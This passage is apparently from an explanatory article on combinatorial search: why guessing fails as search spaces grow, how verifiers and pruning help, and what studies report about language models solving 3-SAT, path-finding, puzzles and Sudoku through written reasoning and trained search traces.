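Published tables of shortest rulers confirm the witness counts. The tables count a ruler and its mirror image as one, and list two rulers with five marks, four with six, five with seven and one with eight. Counting mirror images separately doubles each number.

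Checking an eight-mark ruler takes less than three times as many subtractions as checking a five-mark one, but finding a valid one by guessing takes about 18,000 times as many guesses. Between seven and eight marks, the search space grows 26-fold and the number of valid rulers drops from ten to two, so the odds of a correct guess fall 130-fold.

Keeping a list of failed guesses helps only a little. With K witnesses among N candidates, a search that never repeats a guess needs (N + 1)/(K + 1) guesses on average. For eight marks that is about 369,000, compared with 554,000 when guesses can repeat.

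A language model favours some candidates over others, so its chance of success per attempt, p, can be far higher than the random rate. But p also varies between instances, so an average can be misleading. In Stechly and colleagues' colouring tests, GPT-4 solved 16% of graphs in a single attempt. If it had had a 16% chance on every graph, fifteen attempts would have solved 1 − 0.84^15, or about 93%. The fifteen attempts actually solved 40%, which suggests that GPT-4's chance was close to zero on many of the graphs, where more attempts would help little.

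Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, measure how good a search is by comparing it with independent guessing. If a search with a budget of B steps succeeds with probability P, they compute the probability p that each of B independent guesses would need to match that success rate, which is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/B). A search that succeeds half the time with a budget of 100 steps does as well as 100 guesses that each have about a 1 in 145 chance of being right. If a random guess at the same problem has a one in a million chance, the search is much better than random guessing.

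### Rejecting part of a candidate

Suppose someone building the five-mark ruler starts with marks at 0, 1 and 2. The distance from 0 to 1 equals the distance from 1 to 2, and adding more marks cannot fix that. The one remaining mark could go at any of the eight positions from 3 to 10, so a single comparison rules out eight candidates. Rejecting a partial candidate along with all its completions is called pruning. The builder then returns to an earlier choice and tries the next option, which is called backtracking.

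The same comparison removes 91 candidates from the six-mark problem, 1,540 from the seven-mark problem and 31,465 from the eight-mark problem. An early rejection removes more candidates when more choices remain, so pruning helps more as the search space grows.

Early rejection helps only modestly on the five-mark ruler. If the builder works from left to right, there are 36 ways to place the first two marks between the ends. Twelve of them repeat a distance, and rejecting those removes 40 of the 120 candidates. Of the remaining 24 placements, only three lead to a witness: 1 and 4, 2 and 7, and 3 and 4. The other 21 repeat no distance but have no valid completion. To reject those as well, a checker would have to look beyond the marks already placed and determine whether a valid completion exists.

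Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, calculate how many model calls a checker saves if it can test partial strings. In their simplest example, exactly one string of D bits is valid, and the model generates each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the checker tests only complete strings, the model needs 2^D attempts on average. Each attempt takes D calls, one per bit, for a total of D × 2^D. If the checker tests every partial string, it catches a wrong bit immediately and the model draws that bit again. Each bit then takes two draws on average, so the whole string takes 2D calls. For a 20-bit string, the average falls from about 21 million calls to 40.

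Checking complete guesses takes far more attempts than checking one bit at a time because each check reveals less. When one string in a million is valid, a complete guess is almost certain to be wrong, so checking it gives only about 0.00002 bits of information on average. Checking just the first bit gives one full bit of information because it eliminates half of all the strings, and twenty such checks, one for each bit, identify the answer.

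Astorga and colleagues prove that if the best solution could be any of N candidates, a search that has gathered I bits of information about which one it is can name it with probability at most (I + 1)/log₂N. With a million candidates, succeeding half the time requires about nine bits. A search that learns only whether each complete guess is right would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to gather that much. Because the information needed grows only with the logarithm of N, searching a large space is hopeless only when each step yields almost no information.

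Botta and colleagues' reduction in work depends on a perfect checker of partial strings, and for many problems nobody knows how to build a fast one. Such a checker must decide at every step whether a valid completion exists, like the decider that colours a graph one vertex at a time. Their paper gives the example of choosing items from a list so that the weights add up to an exact target. Checking a complete choice takes one sum, but generating a valid one is NP-hard even when the model only tosses coins. A fast, perfect checker of partial choices would make generation easy, so that checking must be NP-hard too.

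Checking partial answers can help even when the checker is imperfect. Botta and colleagues trained a small model to write balanced strings of two kinds of brackets, and a simple classifier to detect errors from the model's internal representations. When the classifier flagged an error, an outside program erased the last few tokens and the model continued from there. On openings where the model usually failed, up to four corrections of six tokens each raised its success rate from 33% to 92%. The classifier had been trained on openings of this kind, so a fairer test is a fresh set of 10,000 unusual openings, on which errors fell from 240 to about 179.

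The gain was smaller still on a more realistic task, writing test cases for a short Python function. CodeLlama, an open model for programming, produced 71% of the requested number of distinct, correct tests with the classifier and 66% without it. It also produced 66% with a classifier that returned random scores. The results varied enough between runs that the advantage is uncertain.

### When the checker makes mistakes

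Suppose one candidate in a million is valid, and a checker correctly classifies 99% of valid candidates and 99% of invalid ones. If it checks all one million, it will probably accept the valid one, but it will also accept 1% of the invalid ones, or about 10,000. An accepted candidate then has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being valid. On a test where half the candidates are valid, 99% of the candidates the same checker accepts would be valid.

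The ruler counts show how quickly this problem grows. If the same checker judged every candidate, 77% of the five-mark rulers it accepted would be valid on average. For six marks the figure would be 30%, for seven 2%, and for eight about one in 5,600. The checker is equally accurate at every length, but longer rulers have far more invalid candidates for each valid one, so more of those it accepts are mistakes. When only one candidate in a million is valid, an accepted candidate has an even chance of being valid only if the checker wrongly accepts no more than about one in a million invalid candidates.

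If the errors were independent, a second check would cut the 10,000 false acceptances to about 100, and a third would leave about one. But a model tends to repeat its own errors, which is why majority voting helped so little with the hasty proof-checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested. An exact program avoids these errors when it checks complete rulers, colourings and timetables. It doesn't determine whether a partial candidate is promising, so searches often use a model to judge that.

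Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested searches of this kind on school and competition mathematics. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote several possible next steps for each partial solution. A second model of the same size scored the extended solutions, and the program kept only the highest-scoring ones. They compared this with having the first model write the same number of complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if any of the final solutions was correct, so neither method had to pick out the right one.

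On the hardest competition problems, a search guided by a checker that estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer did 7 percentage points better than independent attempts with one final solution, but 24 points worse with 32. On the easiest problems, it went from 12 points ahead to 3 behind. Each independent attempt is a new chance to find the right path, whereas the branches of a guided search all depend on the same checker. Once the checker has discarded every partial solution that could have worked, following more of the remaining branches can't bring them back.

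Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of the failures to selection. In those cases the model had written a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the checker ranked every such solution too low to keep. Selection failed most often where valid paths were sparse, partly because there were fewer valid solutions to pick. The program kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step, so a random choice would almost never miss if half of them were valid, but would miss 87.5% of the time if only one was. Still, a useful checker should help most where random choice does badly, and these checkers often failed there. Choosing partly at random, while still favouring high scores, improved selection by 5 to 12 percentage points on problems at difficulty levels absent from the training data.

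Unlike pruning in the ruler problem, this kind of selection can discard the only witness. A repeated distance proves that a partial ruler has no valid completion, whereas a low score is only a prediction. Yu and colleagues used small models both to solve and to check, and they note that larger checkers with more training data might fail less often.

### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

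Solving a 3-SAT problem means finding true-or-false values for its variables that satisfy every clause, a three-part condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments regardless of the number of clauses, so researchers can change the difficulty by adding clauses without changing the size of the search space.

Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and m random clauses, the average number of witnesses is 2^n × (7/8)^m. For 100 variables, this gives about 5 trillion witnesses at 3 clauses per variable, 220,000 at 4.27 and fewer than one at 5.2.

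Near 4.27 clauses per variable, roughly half of all random formulas have no witness, but the average number of witnesses stays high because some formulas have enormous numbers of them. With many variables, almost every formula well below this ratio is satisfiable and almost every formula well above it is not. Researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition, and methods from statistical physics predict that it occurs near 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that a random formula with 4.268 clauses per variable is almost certainly unsatisfiable once the number of variables is large enough. The best earlier upper bound was 4.4898. Random formulas have been proved almost certainly satisfiable only up to a ratio of 3.52, and it remains open whether the transition settles at one fixed ratio as formulas grow.

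Solvers work hardest near the transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas. With few clauses, most early choices can still be extended to a satisfying assignment. With many, contradictions appear after the first few choices, so a solver can prune large parts of the search space. Near the transition, a solver may extend a partial assignment a long way before reaching a contradiction. Blind guessing fails even on formulas that are easy for a solver. At 3 clauses per variable and 100 variables, only about four in a billion billion assignments work.

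#### How language models behave across the transition

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2025) tested models on random formulas with up to 10 variables, some rewritten as puzzles about ordering food for a group. Each diner was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The models had to produce an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the transition on either side, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, did better near the transition than the others did on the easy formulas.

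Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so the size of the search cannot explain the low scores, as was also true for colouring a ten-vertex graph. Reporting too often that no solution exists cannot explain them either, because about half the formulas at the transition are unsatisfiable and always giving that answer would have scored far more than 10%.

Among satisfiable formulas, the models other than R1 did better when a larger share of assignments worked, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the share. The guessing formula predicts the other models' pattern, but a model that makes reasonable choices and never backtracks would also show it, since it is less likely to hit a dead end when many assignments work. The other models' scores also dipped near the transition for 2-SAT, in which each clause has two literals. A fast algorithm can solve any 2-SAT formula, and R1 solved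 nearly all of those it was given.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) found a different pattern on larger formulas. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, whatever the ratio. That answer is almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5.5, so their accuracy fell steeply across the transition even though their behaviour did not change. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as clauses were added, but its answers shifted later and more gradually than the correct answers did. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports the same bias in an older model, Llama3-70B, which wrongly claimed a solution for 80% of unsatisfiable formulas.

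Zhang and colleagues took unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable and made a satisfiable version of each with a small edit, such as reversing one requirement. A model earned credit only if it classified both versions correctly, so that always giving the same answer would score zero. Tossing a coin for each formula would score 25% on average. With 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%, while most models not trained to reason at length scored below 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but this figure is rough because only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit.

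The two studies need not conflict. On formulas with at most 10 variables, models may find contradictions among many clauses or guess that a long list is unsatisfiable, and either would raise their scores on formulas above the transition. At 75 variables, most models did neither. In both studies, the number of clauses per variable affects several things at once, including the number of witnesses, the length of the prompt and how much computation a solver needs.

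In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) tried to separate solver difficulty from the number of clauses, using unsatisfiable formulas built from graphs. Each edge gets the value 0 or 1, and the formula specifies whether the edges at each vertex must have an odd or even sum. Adding the sums at all the vertices counts every edge twice, so the result must be even. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of vertices must have odd sums. Solvers can prove this quickly, step by step, for ladder-shaped graphs, but the usual kind of proof becomes exponentially long for densely interconnected graphs called expanders. Both kinds of formula have almost the same number of clauses per variable.

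Formulas that were harder for the solver were not consistently harder for the models. Going by solver difficulty, all three models should have done better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did, by 20 percentage points, and Mistral Large 3 did, by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32, so the average difference was less than 2 points. The models also answered only 0% to 27% of the random unsatisfiable formulas with 6 clauses per variable correctly, although these were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for the solver.

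The solver hit 51 times as many dead ends on expanders as on ladders at about 60 variables, but the accuracy results come from formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where the gap was much smaller (around three to four times for up to 24 variables). The comparison is therefore weaker than the 51-fold figure suggests. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers, so the test could not show whether they would find it harder to construct a witness for the formulas that were harder for the solver.

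Verma found a much larger effect from a change that makes no logical difference. The test formulas encoded the impossible task of giving each pigeon its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five formulas unsatisfiable in their standard form. After Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, the model was right only 7% of the time, although the search space and the shortest proof were the same size as before.

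## What goes wrong when a model searches in its own written reasoning?

Pruning and backtracking save work only if the search keeps a record of its current position, and a model without tools can keep that record only in its reasoning trace.

### What a search has to keep

A systematic search has to keep track of the current partial candidate, the untried options at each choice, and what has already failed. Suppose someone is building the five-mark ruler of length 11 and has placed marks at 0, 1, 3 and 11. A mark at any of the seven remaining positions would repeat a distance. They should remove the 3, keep the 1 and try 4, which leads to the witness 0, 1, 4, 9, 11. If they also remove the 1 and try 2 in its place, they miss that witness. If they forget that 3 has failed, they may repeat all seven checks.

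A program that always tries positions in increasing order needs very little memory to keep track of what has failed. By the time it reaches 0, 2, 7, it has dealt with every ruler that begins 0, 1 and every ruler that begins 0, 2 and then 3, 4, 5 or 6. The current candidate is therefore enough to work out which options have failed and which comes next. A searcher that jumps to whatever looks promising has to write its failures down.

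After a model gives up on 3, it has to work out which marks are still in place, because the abandoned marks stay in the trace. Unless it writes out the current state again, it must reconstruct it from passages that may be thousands of tokens back. Models trained to reason at length often write that an attempt has failed and go back, though they may not return to the right place. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) therefore overstates the problem for these models when it argues that step-by-step written reasoning has no mechanism for revising earlier conclusions and that contradictions build up unnoticed as a result.

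*ChainSearch* (2026) presents a trace format for a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The trace contains each state of the search, and a special token marks each return to an earlier state. The example traces come from a search program, and a model would have to learn the format from them.

### An audit of reasoning traces

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) examined how six reasoning models kept track of their work. They call a search systematic if every step is legal, the search reaches a solution, and no step is superfluous. A step is superfluous if removing it would lose neither a solution nor a dead end. By this definition, even a perfect search for a five-mark ruler of length 10 would not be systematic, because there is no solution to reach.

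They chose eight tasks with standard procedures:

- counting a symbol in a string
- finding the largest number in each window of a sequence
- counting islands on a grid
- finding the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another
- merging points into clusters
- factorising a number
- listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items
- playing the Game of 24

The models could reason at any length, but had to finish with a trace in a fixed notation, with one line per step, which a program could compare line by line with a correct trace. Most of these tasks have a fixed procedure that involves no guessing, and only the Game of 24 is much like searching for a ruler.

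Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli sort the errors into three classes. In one, *invalid exploration*, the model takes an illegal step, skips part of the search space or returns to the wrong partial candidate. For example, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was asked to count the letter h in an 80-character string. It skipped a group of letters, continued past the end of the string to a 95th character, and reported five h's when there were four. A larger model from the same family miscounted a list of 30 numbers as 29 and left out the last window.

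*Unnecessary exploration* means repeating attempts the model has already made. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It alternated between two attempts about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens without answering. Neither attempt could have worked, because each already used all four numbers and still needed dividing by an unspecified "something". On the same puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

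*Evaluation errors* include faulty arithmetic, reasoning from an out-of-date state, and giving a conclusion that does not match the trace. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to list all its attempts at a Game of 24 puzzle, it listed only a small fraction of them. A model's closing trace may therefore be an incomplete record of its search, which is also a problem for the audit.

These examples show that each error occurs, but not how often. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli asked six models (QwQ-32B, R1, two small models derived from R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) to list distinct orderings, and measured what share of them each model found. The share fell for all six as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. Part of this decline may be due to token limits rather than poor searching. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings, and even at one token per item, the list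 alone would exceed the 32,768-token limit set for the three smaller models.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the audit on newer models.

### A searcher that sometimes skips a branch

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli also give a formula for how skipped branches affect the chance of success. Imagine a search through a series of two-way choices, d levels deep. At each choice, the searcher explores the branch that leads to a particular solution with probability q. Otherwise it skips that branch and everything below it. To reach the solution, it must avoid skipping the right branch at every level, which happens with probability q^(d−1). (Counting d choices instead of d − 1 would change little.)

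The searcher therefore misses this solution with probability 1 − q^(d−1). If there are m solutions and it misses each one independently, it misses them all with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The chance of finding at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The table shows the results for q = 0.99, a searcher that skips the right branch once in a hundred choices.

| Depth | Success with one solution | Success with ten independent solutions |
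|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 200 | 14% | 77% |
| 300 | 5% | 40% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6% |

With ten solutions, this searcher would look nearly perfect on a test that stopped at depth 100. At depth 500 it fails almost every time, although its method and its error rate at each choice are the same. A sudden drop in a model's score is therefore not evidence that the model has changed its method.

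The independence assumption is often unrealistic, because solutions can share much of the path that leads to them. Two of the four five-mark rulers of length 11 begin 0, 2, 7, so a searcher that skips 2 misses both. If all ten solutions at depth 100 differed only in their last few choices, the chance of success would be close to the 37% for a single solution. The formula is much more accurate when solutions diverge near the start. Colourings that differ only by swapping two colours usually diverge within the first few vertices.

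The formula also assumes almost unlimited time. Searching the whole tree at depth 100 could take more than 10³² steps, and no trace is that long. The result also depends heavily on q. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli describe the error rate as the chance of omitting one of the two branches at a choice. If half the omissions fall on the branch without the solution, a 1% error rate gives q = 0.995 rather than 0.99, which raises the chance of success with ten solutions at depth 500 from 6% to 57%. The formula shows how small lapses can add up, but it doesn't predict where a particular model will fail.

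### Is branching to blame?

If skipped branches were the main problem, models should do well on problems with no branches. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using graphs with one-way edges. The model received a list of edges and had to write out a path from a start vertex to a goal, and such a path always existed.

The researchers measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a searcher must explore before it can tell which first step is right. On the hard part of an older benchmark, where the average lookahead was below 2, o3-mini found 99% of the paths and R1 found 96%. The new graphs had lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches, or edges leaving the start. As lookahead increased, the reasoning models' accuracy fell abruptly to zero at roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were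 more branches. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length, also fell to zero, at smaller lookaheads than the reasoning models. The researchers could afford to run the full o3 only on small sets with lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths with two branches and none with more.

In a chain graph, each vertex leads to just one other, so a model has no choices to make and only has to follow the edges, without backtracking. Accuracy held up to greater depths than on graphs with two branches, but it still dropped quickly once the chains became long enough. The longest chains had a depth of 1,536.

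Every model was nearly perfect when the edges of a chain were listed in path order, so answer length can't explain the failures on shuffled chains. Token limits can't explain them either, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached theirs and tended to write less as the lookahead grew. The remaining difficulty is finding the next edge in a long, disordered list, hundreds of times in a row. A model that finds the next edge 99.9% of the time would complete a chain of 1,000 edges only 37% of the time.

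R1's traces on branching graphs contain the same kind of mistake. The researchers read 20 traces with lookaheads of at least 300 in which R1 had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an edge it needed partway along the path. In the other 5, it missed an edge leaving the start, so it ignored a whole branch and followed the wrong one correctly to the end. In 20 other traces, where R1 gave an incorrect path, the most common error was inventing an edge, which it did in 16.

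A failed lookup can be mistaken for a failure of search. R1 skipped branches, as a wandering searcher does, but often because it had missed an edge in the list. Keeping better records of untried options would not help in those cases, because the model never noticed that the option existed.

The effect of branching on difficulty is harder to measure. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 200 vertices, so its edge list is also longer than that of a 100-step chain. A fairer comparison would use edge lists of equal length. A simple program can also find a path in these graphs in time proportional to their size, so they don't have the exponentially growing search spaces of colouring or 3-SAT.

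### Chains of equalities in newer models

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It tests models on random lists of equalities, such as a = b and b = c, by asking whether two variables are equal. This is a graph problem, since two variables are equal if a chain of equalities connects them. The model answers only yes or no and doesn't have to produce the chain, so the task tests recognition.

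With 144 variables, at the density of equalities where each model did worst, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode got about 1% of questions wrong, and R1 got 3.4% wrong. V3.2 in its ordinary mode got more than 90% wrong at its worst density, which is far worse than guessing. It was wrong for 4% of pairs joined by a single equality, 58% of pairs two steps apart and about 85% of pairs three steps apart. The right answer for all these pairs was yes, so V3.2 seems to have mostly answered "no" unless the list joined the two variables directly.

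The reasoning models' low error rates are consistent with the collapse on chain graphs. Both studies used the May 2025 version of R1. It erred on 0.78% of pairs seven steps apart, whereas the chain graphs ran to hundreds of steps and the model had to give the whole path. The results for GPT-5-mini and V3.2 don't show how those models would do on the longer task.

R1's error rate rose from 0.04% on three-step chains to 0.78% on seven-step chains. If the chance of error had been the same at every step, the rate would have only slightly more than doubled. The roughly twentyfold increase suggests that each link also became harder to find, although rates this small are imprecise. The length of the chain seems to have mattered more to R1 than the length of the list, since it did worst on fairly sparse lists, where the chains are longest, and better on dense lists with many more equalities.

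R1 also made more errors when it answered ten questions about one list in a single conversation than when each question came with a fresh list. Even with one question per list, its error rate exceeded 10% at some densities with 200 variables.

### Puzzles with strict rules

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including 3-SAT-like formulas, graph colouring, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A program checked every answer and passed only solutions that broke no rule. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini over 70%. The average pass rate across models fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty.

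The authors argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. One of their own puzzles shows why this doesn't follow. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, and a simple rule determines each of them. A model that followed the rule with 99.9% accuracy per move would succeed 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. (The same arithmetic matters in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study that also used this puzzle.)

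The results by puzzle don't suggest that search is the main obstacle either. GPT-5 Pro solved the satisfiability formulas at all six levels, but from the fourth level on it failed at the Tower of Hanoi, which a player who knows the rule can solve without searching. Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at that level. These comparisons are rough, because the fourth level of one puzzle may not be as hard as the fourth level of another. Utsho and colleagues also don't report how many instances they used at each level, so some results may depend on very few attempts.

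Models scored worst on Sudoku. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the first level, which was meant mainly to check that models understood the rules and the format. The answer had to be a string of 81 digits, so some failures may be copying or formatting errors. The checking program can detect a repeated digit, but its output doesn't show whether the model searched badly or found the right grid and wrote it down wrongly.

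Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at every difficulty level. GPT-5 solved 88 of the 105 puzzles at the easiest level and 6 of the 105 at the hardest. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 each solved at most one at the hardest level.

The researchers could read the traces of the three open models. They used other language models to split these traces into individual claims, such as "this cell contains a tent", and to link each claim to the ones it followed from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. On one type of puzzle, the first error came earlier in failed traces than in successful ones, and failed traces contained more claims that didn't contribute to an answer. The links are imperfect, as only 75.5% of 200 manually checked inferences were fully correct.

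In the successful traces, most of the extra length was checking. Repetition also had a weak positive association with focused reasoning. Restating its progress may help a model whose only working memory is its own text, although Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli would count many repeated steps as unnecessary. Restating the marks in a ruler helps the model continue from the right position, but retrying the same failed sum does not.

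### Failures of search and failures of execution

A model fails at execution when the next step is already determined and it gets that step wrong. The chain graphs are the best evidence of this, because they leave no choices to manage. A model fails at search when it carries out each step correctly but loses track of what it has tried or what remains. QwQ-32B's 90 repetitions are a clear example. Most of the other results could involve both kinds of failure.

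The two are hard to separate partly because searching even a small space can require a long execution. For a ten-variable 3-SAT formula near the transition, rejecting an assignment takes about eight clause checks on average. Trying all 1,024 assignments would therefore take roughly 8,200 checks, several times as many steps as the longest chain graph. The chance of completing them all without an error is about 44% if each check is 99.99% accurate, and well below 1% if each is 99.9% accurate. Pruning reduces the number of checks, but the model then has to keep track of its partial assignments.

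Still, a search can succeed despite errors that would make a chain fail. One wrong edge makes a path invalid, but if the model finds a nonexistent fault in an assignment that is invalid anyway, it still correctly rejects that assignment. If it wrongly accepts an assignment, it can catch the mistake by checking again. The serious error is to reject or skip a valid assignment, though the model may still find another.

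Skipped branches are harder to detect when a model answers that no solution exists, because if the instance has none, the answer is correct however many branches the model missed. R1 also answered that there was no path in graphs that had one, after overlooking a single edge.

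## Can a model be trained to search?

Models that write out a search step by step skip branches and lose their place. Training might fix this, because a solver can generate as many correct search traces as needed for a model to imitate. Two studies tried this, one on cryptarithms and one on Sudoku, and got almost opposite results.

### A search that models failed to copy

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) uses data from a public competition with nine kinds of reasoning problem, each generated by its own program. Entrants received 9,500 solved problems, and the organisers scored them on about 500 hidden ones from the same programs. Entrants had to use NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, and could train only a small add-on called an adapter. The model had 7,680 tokens in which to reason and answer.

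Patel wrote a solver for each of the nine kinds of problem, ran the solvers on newly generated problems, and trained the adapter on the steps they printed as text. The trained model solved about 99% or more of the problems in four of the nine kinds, including Roman numerals and unit conversion.

The hardest kind was a cryptarithm, a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits. With letters as the symbols, one equation might be AB ∗ CC = CDD. Each puzzle gives a few such equations and asks for the result of one more. The solver has to work out which digit each symbol stands for, whether the numbers read forwards or backwards, and what the sign ∗ means, which could be addition, multiplication, remainder or any of about twenty other operations. The generator assigns symbols to digits at random, so the solver can't infer a digit from the symbol itself. One equation is rarely enough to determine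 any of this, so the solver has to try assignments until one satisfies all the equations.

Patel's backtracking program answered 71% of the puzzles in which the final operator sign also appeared in the examples. About a quarter of these puzzles fit more than one answer, so no method could reliably solve them all. Models trained on written-out traces of the search solved between 1% and 7%. Patel saw no improvement from trying eleven trace designs, or from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of giving it traces to copy.

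The share of answers that hit the token limit ranged from 1% to 87% across designs, yet accuracy barely changed, so the limit can't be the main cause of the failure. The choice of model doesn't explain it either. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, solved 1% to 4% after training on the same traces. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved one puzzle in 20 without any extra training.

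#### Verdicts that ignore the evidence

The trained models wrote lines that looked like steps in a search. In one trace, the model tested whether an operator sign could mean multiplication. The second number and the result both ended in 4, so the model had to find a digit whose product with 4 ends in 4. It tried 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and correctly wrote "6*4 ends 4", but it ended the same line with "none matches -> drop" and rejected multiplication, which was the correct operation.

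Patel calls this error verdict-as-token because the model writes its verdict as a stock phrase that doesn't depend on the sums before it. In an audit of 100 traces, the most common type of elimination line appeared 390 times. The arithmetic was correct every time, but the verdict followed from it in only 35% of cases. Half of the traces had gone wrong by about the 550th token.

The way models learn from traces may explain the habit. During training, a model predicts each token of a correct trace from the correct text before it. If a list of failed products usually ends with "none matches", the model can predict those words fairly well without comparing any digits. When it writes its own trace, the same phrase appears where it is false, and later lines build on the mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 made the same kind of error in the Game of 24 without any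 such training.

Some of Patel's designs spelled out the backtracking in full. With those designs, the model ran out of tokens on 64% to 72% of the puzzles because it kept no record of what it had tried and looped.

#### Revealing the key

To find out why the model was failing, Patel added the key, which lists the digit for each symbol, to the prompts and trained the model again. It solved 57% of 42 test puzzles with the full key, compared with 3% on the original task. With half the key, it solved only two, or 4.8%.

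Patel concludes that a model can learn a procedure from written traces only if every step up to the answer follows from earlier ones, with no guessing. The experiment supports the narrower claim that finding the key was the part the model couldn't do. Revealing the key also shortens the trace and removes much of the ambiguity about which answer is right.

More surprisingly, giving the model half the key hardly changed its accuracy, even though this cuts the number of possible assignments from 3.6 million to 120 when all ten digits appear in a puzzle. However, the model still had to identify the operations, and with so few puzzles the true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

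#### The winning entry's catalogue

The competition's winning entry scored 92% across all nine kinds of problem, compared with 85% for Patel's. Its team moved most of the cryptarithm search out of the trace by sorting equations according to their pattern of repeated symbols. The equation AB ∗ CC = CDD has the pattern ABCCCDD, as does any equation whose symbols repeat in the same places. For each pattern, a program listed the operations and digits that could produce it. With ordinary addition, only 89 + 11 = 100 fits ABCCCDD, and no multiplication does. The team trained the model to memorise the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns.

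Given a puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for each equation and starts with the equation that has the fewest. It then checks each candidate against the other equations and rejects it if, for instance, the same symbol would need two different digits.

Patel describes this as memorisation and checking rather than search, but the checking stage is itself a small depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it will go before going back to try the next. The model carries out this search in its trace, so the entry suggests that a model can learn to write out a search if the search is short enough. Cryptarithms made up less than 9% of the test, so the overall score does not show how many the entry solved, although Patel says its accuracy on them was high.

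### A small network that solves Sudoku

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a network to solve Sudoku by writing out a search. The network has the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but only about 42 million parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than Nemotron. Trained only on Sudoku, it solved 98.9% of 100,000 new random puzzles without any outside program. The method prunes and backtracks instead of relying on trial and error, despite the paper's title.

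Each token in a trace stands for one placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. There are 729 of these tokens, plus a few special ones. A trace runs as follows:

1. The prompt lists the digits already in the grid.
2. The network fills in every cell that simple rules can settle, such as a cell where only one digit is possible.
3. If cells remain, it writes a token to mark that the rules have run out, then the number of guesses currently in force, then a guess.
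4. It applies the rules again. If they run out a second time, it raises the number by one and makes another guess.
5. If some cell has no possible digit left, it writes a "dead end" token, returns to its latest guess and tries another digit in the same cell.

The network never erases a move or writes out the grid, so to continue correctly it has to work out the current grid from the list of moves, ignoring those that a dead end has cancelled. The numbers help because they mark how many guesses were in force at each point. Once the trace ends, the solution is the last digit written for each cell.

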